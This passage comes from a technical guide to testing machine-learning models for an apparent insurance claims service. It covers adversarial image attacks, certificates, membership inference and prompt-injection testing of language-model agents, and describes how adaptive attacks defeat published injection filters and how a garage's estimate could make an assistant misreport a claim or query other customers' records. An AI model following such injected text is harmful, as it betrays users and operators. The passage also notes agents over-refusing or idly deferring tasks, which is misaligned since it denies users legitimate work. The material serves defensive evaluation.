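Another check is the first-order stationarity condition, which uses the gradient to estimate how much more the attack could have increased the model's error within the budget. A large value means the search stopped too early. A value near zero is reassuring only if the gradient isn't close to zero, because a model with no usable gradient also scores zero. Talluri reports that an automatic screen using this condition was right in 92 per cent of the cases it flagged, but this figure doesn't show how many masked models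 the screen missed.

**Too few steps.** The cheapest attacks can miss many vulnerable images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives these figures for one defended classifier of small images:

| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 86.36% |
| One step | 60.44% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.70% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 51.07% |
| Worst result per image, including one further attack | 49.73% |
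| AutoAttack | 48.10% |

The tester should keep doubling the number of steps until the result stops falling, and try different step sizes and random starting points. The steps must also be large enough for the attack to cross the full permitted range in the number allowed. With a budget of four, a pixel value may have to move eight levels, from one end of its range to the other, but ten steps of 0.5 can move it only five. Even when more steps no longer lower the result, a different attack may do so, as the lower figure for AutoAttack shows.

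**Too few samples of a randomised defence.** In diffusion purification, the service adds random noise to a photograph and uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean version, which it then classifies. The same photograph can therefore get different grades on different runs. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that these defences failed once the attacker computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness often enough. A majority vote over several runs did not prevent this.

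If an altered photograph gets the grade "moderate" on 10 per cent of runs, the attack will usually fail in a single trial, but 50 trials have a 99.5 per cent chance of at least one success. Talluri proposes at least 50 draws. The tester should average the gradient over many draws while building the attack, then submit the finished photograph as often as a claimant could.

A coding mistake in either the defence or the attack can make a model look robust, so both need scrutiny. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) cites a 2024 paper in which Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, broke a published defence called Sabre by fixing one line of its code.

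### What AttackBench found

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the inventors' own code. They tested the attacks on nine neural networks, some with defences and some without. Five were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, and four on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. To keep the comparison fair, they limited each attack to a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image, enough for about 1,000 steps of PGD. AttackBench kept the best altered image each attack found, whereas many libraries return the last one even if an earlier one was better.

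For each network, the researchers combined all the attacks by taking the smallest successful change to each image. They then scored every attack by how close it came to this combined result:

Optimality = (*A* × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (*A* × ε₀ − area under the combined curve)

*A* is the network's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined attack reduces accuracy to zero. If accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, then *A* × ε₀ is 9. If an attack has an area of 4.5 and the combined attack has an area of 3, the first attack's optimality is (9 − 4.5) / (9 − 3), or 75 per cent. The global score is the average over the networks trained on the same set of images.

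No attack reached 100 per cent, but several came close. When attacks could change every pixel value slightly, a version of APGD, one of AutoAttack's components, had the best score on CIFAR-10, at 97.6 per cent. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

The same attack could perform very differently in different libraries. On CIFAR-10, with the size of a change measured as the sum of the changes to all values, the original version of APGD scored 90.9 per cent and the one in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored 26 per cent. By default, ART's version started the search from five random points instead of one, and it reached the cap on runs before it could look for smaller changes. The gap therefore reflects both the default setting and the cap, and might be smaller for a tester with more computing time.

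An attack's original code isn't always more reliable than a library's version. In tests on ImageNet that allowed small changes to every pixel value, the original APGD scored 39.1 per cent, while the AdvLib library's version, which used a different loss function by default, scored 97 per cent. The researchers also found programming errors that made some attacks crash, for instance when a batch contained an image with a particular label.

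*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, advises testers to audit attack code before relying on it. A practical way to do this is to run two implementations on the same photographs, with the same budget and number of steps, and investigate any large difference. AttackBench can help testers choose an implementation, but it covers only gradient-based attacks on images, so it can't help the insurer choose a query-only attack.

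### Current results on RobustBench

Testers can also compare their results with public ones, because a test that finds far more robustness than anyone else has achieved probably has a fault. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a model by Bartoldson and colleagues led the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 in June 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the project's documentation, lists the model's accuracy as 93.68 per cent without an attack and 73.71 per cent when the attacker may change each colour value by up to eight steps out of 255.

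The same table puts MeanSparse second, with 73.10 per cent under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) instead names it the most robust model, with 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack. RobustBench also accepts results from other attacks, so a stronger attack than AutoAttack may explain its lower figure. Even the leading models fail on about a quarter of these images when attacked.

Bunzel also compared models on the ranking with undefended models of the same or a related design:

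| Images and budget | Defended models | Mean accuracy without attack | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

CIFAR-100 images are as small as CIFAR-10's but are divided into 100 classes. The ImageNet comparison matches every defended model with an undefended model of the same design, while many of the CIFAR comparisons use an undefended model of only a related design.

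If the insurer measured a robust accuracy of 90 per cent at eight steps, a faulty test would be a more likely explanation than a breakthrough. But the comparison with RobustBench's ranking is rough, because three grades of damage may be easier or harder to separate than ten kinds of object. The ranking is also little help in judging randomised defences, because RobustBench accepts only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't run their own optimisation for each input.

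### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change to an input within a stated distance will alter its classification, whatever method the attacker uses.

One way to obtain a certificate is interval bound propagation, which follows ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes twice the first minus three times the second must produce a number between −0.1 and 0.9. The method certifies a photograph if the lowest possible score for its class is above the highest possible score for any other class. The ranges tend to widen with every layer, so developers have to train the network to keep them narrow. In Jung and Szyller's experiments on CIFAR-10, a network trained this way got 36 per cent of ordinary images right, while the same design with adversarial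 training got 84 per cent right.

Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. The service makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, and returns the most common classification. A small change to the photograph barely alters the range of noisy copies, so it can't alter the vote by much. The certified distance is:

*r* = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning class's share of the vote, and *p*₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, *r* is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. The guarantee is statistical, because the shares come from a sample, and it applies only if the live service also classifies noisy copies.

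A distance of 0.32 is small when measured as the straight-line distance between two images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by one step out of 255 moves the image a distance of √150,528 / 255 = 1.52, which is far outside the certificate.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, mainly because a certificate shows how far an input is from the nearest change of class, not whether its present class is right. A claimant could retouch a photograph until the classifier grades it moderate, and that wrong grade might also be certified. A classifier that gave every photograph the same grade could certify all of them. They also say that certificates can help an attacker by showing which changes can't work, and that they usually don't cover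 rotated or shifted images. They fear that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to drop other precautions.

The paper also considers two objections. One is that an incomplete improvement in security is still an improvement. Cullen and colleagues accept this but expect the false confidence to outweigh the benefit. The other is that researchers develop these methods for specialists and can't be responsible for what others expect of the methods. They reply that managers without technical training will rely on the certificates too, and need clear explanations of the limits.

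Their criticism applies mainly to live use, where nobody knows the right grade in advance. A tester does know it, and can calculate the share of photographs that the classifier both grades correctly and certifies. This certified accuracy is a lower limit on the share that would still be graded correctly under any attack within the certified distance, and accuracy under the attacks actually tried is an upper limit. If 38 per cent of photographs have certificates for the correct grade and 55 per cent are still graded correctly under attack, the true figure lies between 38 and 55 per cent, provided that both results use the same measure of distance.

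The software that produces certificates can also be wrong. Talluri reports that the SoundnessBench benchmark exposed bugs in three established verification tools, and Jung and Szyller cite work in which rounding errors invalidated certificates. The tester should therefore attack certified photographs within their certified distance, where a single successful attack disproves the certificate.

### Auditing a training method with planted examples

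Robust accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show how easily the weakest examples fail. In November 2026, Jung and Szyller proposed testing for this with canaries, which in their method are training images that the tester deliberately mislabels.

They first train a reference model and use it to choose images close to the boundary between two classes. For each image they take the lead of the correct class over the runner-up and subtract an estimate of how far an attack could reduce it:

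Selection score = lead − ε × sum of the absolute values of the lead's gradient

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a lead of 2, a budget of 0.03 and a gradient sum of 50, the score is 0.5. The method relabels each of the lowest-scoring images as its runner-up class and trains a new model with these canaries in place of the originals. If the new model has learned a canary's wrong label, the method uses PGD to look for a small change to the image that restores the right one.

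These are the results on CIFAR-10 for three kinds of adversarial training, with 1 per cent of the training images mislabelled and a budget of eight steps:

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Success of an ordinary attack | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

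In the Madry case, four steps were enough to restore 61 per cent of the learned canaries. The researchers conclude that standard tests overlook severe weaknesses. With two certified defences, they found no successful change within a certified distance, but these distances were much shorter for canaries than for regular images. Under randomised smoothing, the average was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for regular images.

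The high restoration rates don't estimate how many ordinary photographs a claimant could exploit. A canary has a wrong label in a region where similar images have the right one, so it isn't surprising that a small change often brings the right label back. Comparing training methods is also difficult because the models learned different numbers of the 500 canaries planted in each case. The attack restored the right label for 307 of the 337 canaries the Madry model learned, and for 315 of the 490 the TRADES model learned.

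The audit also requires training a separate model, so it assesses the training method rather than the classifier in use. The insurer could try the audit when choosing between training methods, but should decide whether the classifier passes by testing attacks against the classifier itself.

### Changes to real objects

A budget of a few steps per pixel value assumes that someone would notice a larger change. In the claims service, nobody looks at a photograph that the classifier grades moderate, so a claimant can retouch it as crudely as they like. The insurer should extend the robustness curve well beyond four steps and also test pasted-in scratches and heavy filters.

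Small budgets also exclude changes that would look innocent to a person. A sticker may alter 1 per cent of the pixels by 200 steps each, and rotating a photograph slightly can change nearly every pixel value while the damage looks the same. Yet small budgets allow precise patterns that a claimant could put into an image file but not onto a car, where the light, the angle and the camera would distort them.

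To test attacks that change the car's appearance, the tester needs to photograph real stickers, dirt and reflections from several angles and distances. A sticker meant to fool a self-driving car has to work in many successive images, but a claimant can take 40 photographs and upload the one that fools the model. The tester should therefore count an attack as successful if the model gives the wrong grade to any permitted photograph of the car.

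### Scoring models for tabular data

Small changes to numbers make even less sense as a limit when a model scores records made up of separate fields. Suppose the insurer adds a model that scores claims for fraud using the driver's age, the type of accident, and the costs of parts, labour and the whole repair. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on attacks against such models and identified three kinds of constraint:

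- Some fields are fixed. The insurer already knows the driver's age, so the attacker can't change it.
- Each field has permitted values. A cost can't be negative, and the type of accident must be one of those on the form.
- Fields depend on each other. The costs of parts and labour must add up to the total.

A numerically small change can also alter what a record means. In one of their examples, changing "employed" to "unemployed" on a loan application affects only one field, but the lender would be right to refuse the loan. Of the 53 papers, judging by their titles and abstracts, 23 focused on whether an attack was feasible, and only one examined whether the altered record would look plausible to an expert.

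*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, November 2026) presents AURORA, an open-source testing tool, and reports a trial on a model that detects network intrusions with 99.74 per cent accuracy. The model is built from decision trees and provides no gradients, so PGD would not work on it. The researchers instead attacked 1,000 records with methods that need only the model's outputs.

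HopSkipJumpAttack, a query-only method developed for images, changed the model's classification of 81.8 per cent of the records, but it put numbers as high as 247,739 into fields that can only be 0 or 1. When the researchers forced its results to fit the rules for each field, the rate fell to 42.9 per cent. A2PM, which accounts for the structure of the records, reached 89.2 per cent. It took less than a second for all 1,000 records, while HopSkipJumpAttack took more than three minutes.

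AURORA gives less weight to altered records that are invalid or far from the original, which reduced the 81.8 per cent to 0.12. It then calculates a score out of 100:

Robustness score = 100 − (success at reaching a chosen class + share of classifications changed + relative loss of accuracy) / 3

All three terms are percentages, and the first two include the adjustment for realism. The same model received very different scores depending on the attacks:

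| Attacks | Average over all attacks | Most effective attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Developed for images, without constraints | 83 ("very robust") | 73 ("robust") |
| Suited to tabular data | 65 ("robust") | 13 ("not robust") |

The model scored 83 because the tool discounted nearly all the successful attacks as unrealistic, so the score doesn't show that the model resisted attacks. Silva and colleagues present it as an example of how a tester could misjudge a model. The average of 65 also overstates the model's robustness, since it includes an attack that failed on every record. These results come from one model with only four input fields, so the exact figures may not apply to other models.

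For the fraud model, the tester should discard invalid records instead of giving them a small weight, and continue the attacks until they produce enough valid ones to judge. The acceptance criterion should apply to the worst valid result for each claim. For example, a garage might move part of the bill from labour to parts without changing the total, and the tester can try every such split in steps of ten euros.

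## Testing the integrity of language models and agents

When testing attacks that use text, the tester limits where the attacker can write, how much they can write, and how many attempts they get. For a claimant's retouched photograph, the tester can limit the size of the change instead. That doesn't work for text, because one changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while an added paragraph may look ordinary in a repair estimate.

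Gradients are also less useful for language models because text is discrete and a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and recommend searching through different wordings directly.

The output may also be an action. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a payment system or an email account. The claims assistant is a simple agent because it can query a database. The tester therefore has to check what it did as well as what it wrote.

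### Who writes the text and whose rules it breaks

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely. A tester can separate them by asking who controls the hostile text and whose rules it breaks:

| Attack | Who writes the hostile text | Whose rules it breaks | Example in the claims service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The developer's or operator's limits on what the model may produce | A claimant gets the assistant to write a fraudulent email |
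| Direct prompt injection | The user | The operator's instructions for this service | A claimant gets the assistant to ignore its system prompt |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party, in content that the system reads | The user's instructions, and usually the operator's too | A garage's estimate makes the assistant misreport the claim |

One message can be both a jailbreak and a direct injection, but an indirect injection needs a different test because the user is not the attacker and has a task of their own.

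In a jailbreak test, the tester sends requests that the model should refuse, and a person or a program has to judge whether each answer gives real help. The tester should also send harmless requests on similar subjects, such as how insurers detect forged invoices, to check whether the model refuses too much.

### How an agent test works

An agent test runs in a copy of the system with invented accounts, so that a successful attack does no damage. It has five steps:

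1. The tester gives the agent a user task, such as paying the bill in a certain file.
2. The tester places an attacker's goal, such as a payment to another account, in content that the agent will read while doing the task.
3. The agent works until it finishes or reaches a limit on the number of steps.
4. A program checks the final state of the system to see whether the agent paid the bill.
5. A separate check shows whether money went to the attacker's account.

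*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) favors checking the environment's final state over searching the agent's text or asking another model, because state checks distinguish a successful attack from a hallucinated tool call. Some harmful actions, such as reading a record, leave the final state unchanged, so the tester also needs the log of tool calls.

A test can use a strict or relaxed definition of a successful attack. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a strict success requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the right details, while a relaxed success also includes attempts with wrong or missing details. A payment that fails because the agent mistyped the account number counts only as a relaxed success. Reporting both is useful because the agent may enter the number correctly on the next attempt.

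Three metrics summarise the results:

- **Task completion without attack:** the share of attack-free runs in which the agent completes the user's task.
- **Task completion under attack:** the same share when the hostile text is present.
- **Attack success rate:** the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent can do what both the user and the attacker want. Suppose 100 attacked runs end like this:

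| | Attacker's goal reached | Attacker's goal not reached |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | 10 | 70 |
| User's task not completed | 5 | 15 |

Task completion under attack is 80 per cent and the attack success rate is 15 per cent. The ten runs in which the agent completed the task and the attack also succeeded are especially worrying, because the user got what they asked for and has no reason to investigate. In the 15 runs where the task was not completed and the attack failed, the attacker still disrupted the service if the agent normally completes those tasks.

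An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it does very little. *Render Before Reading* describes trials in which no attacks succeeded, but the agents had often put off financial actions because the details were unclear. The researchers then prompted the agents to act more independently, which reduced the risk of mistaking inaction for robustness.

### AgentDojo and its successors

Much of this design comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging service Slack. AgentDojo originally had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). *SecOPD* (2026) reports that version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, including 560 in the workspace. If all 144 banking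 attacks succeeded against an agent and all the others failed, its overall attack success rate would be only 15 per cent, so testers need to report results for each environment.

AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed template, and some newer models resist it without any added defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack had a success rate of 0.3 per cent against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so almost any defence tested against it on that model would appear highly effective.

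Later benchmarks extend AgentDojo. Ma and colleagues describe AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, and DTap, which has more than 50 simulated environments modelled on widely used services. Their own AutoDojo keeps the environments of AgentDojo and AgentDyn but adds an attacker that adapts to the defence. Model developers have made similar changes. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports tests on a version of AgentDojo in which a language model could refine each attack up to six times. AgentDojo's environments are therefore still useful, but testing against its fixed attack is no longer enough to support a claim of robustness.

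### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most with attack success rates originally reported as near zero. Some defences changed the prompt, while others trained the model on known attacks, used a second model as a filter, or relied on information hidden from the attacker.

All the attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and used the promising candidates to propose new ones. The reinforcement learning version updated the attacking model's parameters as it learned which texts scored well. In the evolutionary search version, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

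The defences were weaker than originally reported. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo, but the search attack raised it to 96 per cent. Data Sentinel, a detector, had reportedly missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attack evaded it every time. Attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers, both defences against jailbreaks.

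The researchers also ran AgentDojo's fixed attack and their search attack on the same 80 scenarios. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the results were:

| Defence | How it works | User tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks text to show what the model should trust | 75% | 28% | 99% |
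| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The task completion figures cover all 97 user tasks. PIGuard resisted best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence, which is fewer than the 200 documents the garage in the claims example can practise with.

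Human testers found weaknesses that the automated search missed. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search. A company with two testers would therefore probably find fewer weaknesses than the hundreds of people who competed.

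Some conditions also favoured the attacker. The search received the filters' confidence scores, which an attacker would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make the agent fix its plan before it reads outside content, because attacks on most of the chosen scenarios would be bound to fail. The results are strong evidence against the defences tested, but don't show that every design is equally weak.

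### Less information, different defences

In AutoDojo, the attacker gets much less information and sees only how often an injection succeeds, which a thief could measure by counting the payments that arrive. Over six rounds, a language model studies earlier attempts and proposes a new text. The same text has to work on agents with different user requests, because the attacker doesn't know which agent will read it.

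Fixed attacks overstated the protection from several filters. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, when the attacks varied, their success rate rose from zero to 28.0 per cent against PIGuard, from 12.6 to 33.4 per cent against DataFilter, and from 7.2 to 15.4 per cent against Protect AI. A filter can learn to recognise the usual wording of an attack but miss a harmful request that is worded differently.

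Defences that restrict the agent's actions did better. CaMeL and ROPE track where each piece of data came from and keep untrusted data away from consequential actions. If their rules are correct, an attacker can't bypass them by rewording the attack. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models. ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points.

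The success of an attack also depends on how much the user's request leaves to outside content, and Ma and colleagues sorted tasks on this basis. A request to change an address to a stated one is fully specified, while a request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves the actions open. Under AutoDojo, attacks on PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini succeeded 17.3 per cent of the time on fully specified tasks and 54.2 per cent on tasks that left the action open. If a user has asked the agent to follow a list, an attacker can add an item to it. A test that uses only precise requests will therefore underestimate the risk.

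Web agents have similar problems. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tests them with harmless-looking pop-ups on copies of ten websites. The pop-ups' buttons lead to a download or to a page controlled by the attacker. The benchmark records whether the agent reaches that page (diversion), interacts with it (engagement) and completes the attacker's goal (compromise). An adaptive attacker, who knows how each defence works, can refine a pop-up over ten rounds.

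The compromise rate under adaptive attack averaged about 92 per cent, but that average says little about adaptation. An undefended agent already fell to 89 to 92 per cent of the fixed attacks, and most defences barely reduced this. The agent also ran on a small open model, so a stronger one might do better. More can be learned from the defences that had worked against the fixed pages:

| Defence | Type of agent | Compromise on fixed pages | Compromise on adapted pages |
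|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Reads screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Reads screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Reads screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Reads screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |

SnapGuard did well on the fixed pages partly by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the image's visual complexity, which was triggered by plain borders in many screenshots. The attacker could evade the check by changing the page's appearance.

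Zhang and colleagues also retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages. The compromise rate on the fixed pages fell to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1 per cent to 38.9 per cent for one type of agent and 76.7 per cent for the other. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general.

### Figures from model developers

Some system cards, the documents developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks, include rates for prompt injection. These rates are hard to compare without knowing the setting, the number of attempts and what each percentage counts.

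Reported attack success rates for the same model can differ widely. Anthropic reported that 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against its older model Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser with improved safeguards, when an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. In a different test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate was 4.7 per cent for one attempt and 63 per cent for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The 1.4 per cent is a share of all attacks, while the 63 per cent is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works.

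The interface can matter just as much. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that none of 200 attacks succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent.

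Later figures are much lower. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. On a newer benchmark from Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and Anthropic, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. According to TechFeed, this benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced an older one on which Claude models had almost no room to improve. One scenario out of 28 would be 3.6 per cent, so the 2.0 per cent is evidently not the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded.

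In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the external benchmark for indirect injection. But robustness doesn't always improve from one model to the next. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises the earlier Mythos 5 card for reporting weaker protection against injection under a reassuring headline.

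The insurer can use such figures to choose a model, but not to judge its own assistant, because the assistant has been tuned further and has its own system prompt and access to a database.

### What fixed attacks are good for

Fixed attacks require far fewer runs of the agent than adaptive ones. One stored attack on each of 80 scenarios takes 80 runs, while an adaptive search with up to 800 queries per scenario could take 64,000. The insurer can run a fixed set every night and keep the adaptive test for major releases.

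Fixed sets are also easier to repeat. If version 3.3 of the assistant fails on more of the same documents than version 3.2, the attacker's skill can't explain the difference. Search results vary from run to run, and Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to do considerably better than one. A new search on each version could therefore make an unchanged assistant look better or worse.

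Ma and colleagues found that AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack against some weak defences, partly because it had to produce a text different from those it started with. Testers should therefore run both attacks and combine the results for each target.

To keep its fixed set useful, the insurer should add successful new attacks and withhold some of them from the developers. Otherwise, the developers may end up training the filter to recognise the test documents.

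### Correcting the errors of an automated judge

A program can check whether the assistant ran a forbidden query, but checking other goals requires interpreting language. In one scenario on the insurer's list, a garage's estimate makes the assistant falsely tell staff that an engineer has inspected the car. The assistant's summary could make this claim in many ways, or it could correctly state that no inspection has taken place. Testers often use another language model to judge such cases.

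The judge may miss a successful attack or count a failed one as successful. Errors are also more likely when an automated attacker learns which outputs the judge scores highly. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model got a high score by repeating a string many times, although the score did not show whether the defence worked. The researchers checked their attacks by hand. Even AgentDojo's automatic checks failed in some cases during their competition, and human judges had to decide appeals.

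If the tester knows the judge's error rates, a standard formula from medical testing can correct the result. The *detection rate* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the *false positive rate* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The observed rate combines the two:

Observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

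Rearranging this gives:

True rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the judge has a false positive rate of 4 per cent and a detection rate of 90 per cent, and it reports success in 30 of 500 summaries, or 6 per cent. The corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or about 2.3 per cent. Only about ten of the 30 reported successes are likely to be real, and the judge has probably missed one more.

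The tester has to estimate both error rates from summaries that people have labelled, preferably from the same test, so the correction is less certain than it looks. If the 4 per cent comes from eight errors in 200 failed attacks, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 7.7 per cent. At 1.7 per cent, the corrected attack success rate would be 4.9 per cent. At 6 per cent or more, the formula would give zero or a negative number, so the judge's errors alone could explain the result.

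With only 30 reported successes, it is better to read them all. If ten are real, the tester can divide by the detection rate to account for those the judge missed, which gives 10 / 0.90 = 11.1, or 2.2 per cent of 500. This estimate no longer depends on the false positive rate. The tester should also read a random sample of the remaining 470, since the judge may detect a new style of attack less reliably.

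Repeated attempts make false positives much more damaging. If the judge's errors are independent, an estimate that never succeeds has a 1 − 0.96^10 = 34 per cent chance of at least one false positive in ten submissions. About 17 of 50 harmless estimates would count as broken. The formula above corrects the share of trials that succeed, not the share of estimates that succeed at least once, so people should confirm each reported success before the tester applies a criterion based on the second share.

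### Testing the claims assistant

The insurer's main test runs version 3.2 of the assistant in a copy of the service with invented customers. The user tasks should include both precise requests, such as asking for the total on an estimate, and open ones, such as telling the assistant to deal with whatever the garage needs. The attacker's goal is to make the assistant query another customer's record, which is an integrity failure even if no data reaches the garage.

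The tester first submits 50 ordinary estimates to measure task completion, then adds the hostile instructions from the fixed set. For the adaptive test, the attacker practises with 200 documents on separate claims and sees the assistant's replies. The tester then freezes the best attacks and submits them with the 50 test estimates, ten times each. The practice claims are separate because an attack tuned to the test claims might not work as well on new ones.

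The insurer might compare three configurations, with these invented results:

| Configuration | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Estimates broken by fixed attacks | Estimates broken by adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 94% | 86% | 20 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Document filter | 83% | 80% | 1 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Database access limited to the customer's own claim | 92% | 85% | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

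The insurer allows no more than one broken estimate, so the filter would pass against the fixed attacks but fail against the adaptive ones. Limiting database access is the better choice here because it works whatever the document contains, provided that the service takes the customer's identity from the login and never from the estimate. The tester should try to get around that condition too, for example with a claim that involves two policyholders.

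The restriction doesn't prevent the assistant from falsely stating that an engineer has inspected the car, because it can write that without running a query. The garage can submit 20 documents but never sees the summaries, so the tester should develop the attacks on another model and transfer them to the assistant. A second run in which the attacker can see the summaries gives a worst case. If the attacks still succeed too often, the insurer can take the inspection status from its own records and show it to staff separately from the assistant's summary.

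## Testing whether a model reveals its training data

A trained model can reveal details of its training data even when the data files are secure. The insurer trained its damage classifier on customers' photographs and tuned its assistant on old claims correspondence, so it needs to know what an outsider could learn about this data from the models. An attacker can use membership inference to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, and extraction to recover the record's text. Leaks of documents that the assistant reads while running need separate tests.

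The mere fact that a record was in the training data can be sensitive. Suppose the other driver in an accident has a photograph of the damaged car and wants to know whether its owner made a claim. If the driver can find out that the photograph was in the classifier's training data, they know that the owner made one.

### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

Training lowers a model's loss on its training data, so a low loss on a photograph suggests that the model was trained on it. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that a photograph is a "member" of the training data whenever its loss is below a threshold. Suppose the classifier gives the correct grade a probability of 98 per cent for one photograph and 60 per cent for another. The losses are 0.02 and 0.51, so with a threshold of 0.1 the attacker would call only the first photograph a member.

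But some photographs are simply easy to grade, and almost any classifier has a low loss on them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, allowed for this with the likelihood-ratio attack, which works as follows:

1. Collect photographs like those in the target's training data, and train many reference models (also called shadow models) on random halves of them. Each photograph is then in the training data of about half the models.
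2. For each photograph, record the probability *p* that each reference model gives to the correct grade. Convert it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because these values roughly follow a normal curve.
3. Fit one normal curve to the values from models that trained on the photograph, and another to the values from models that did not.
4. Convert the target's probability in the same way, and divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.
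5. Guess "member" if this ratio exceeds a threshold.

In this invented example, every curve has a standard deviation of 1:

| | Ordinary photograph | Unusual photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Average value from models that trained on it | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Average value from the other models | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Target's probability for the correct grade | 98% (value 3.9) | 98% (value 3.9) |
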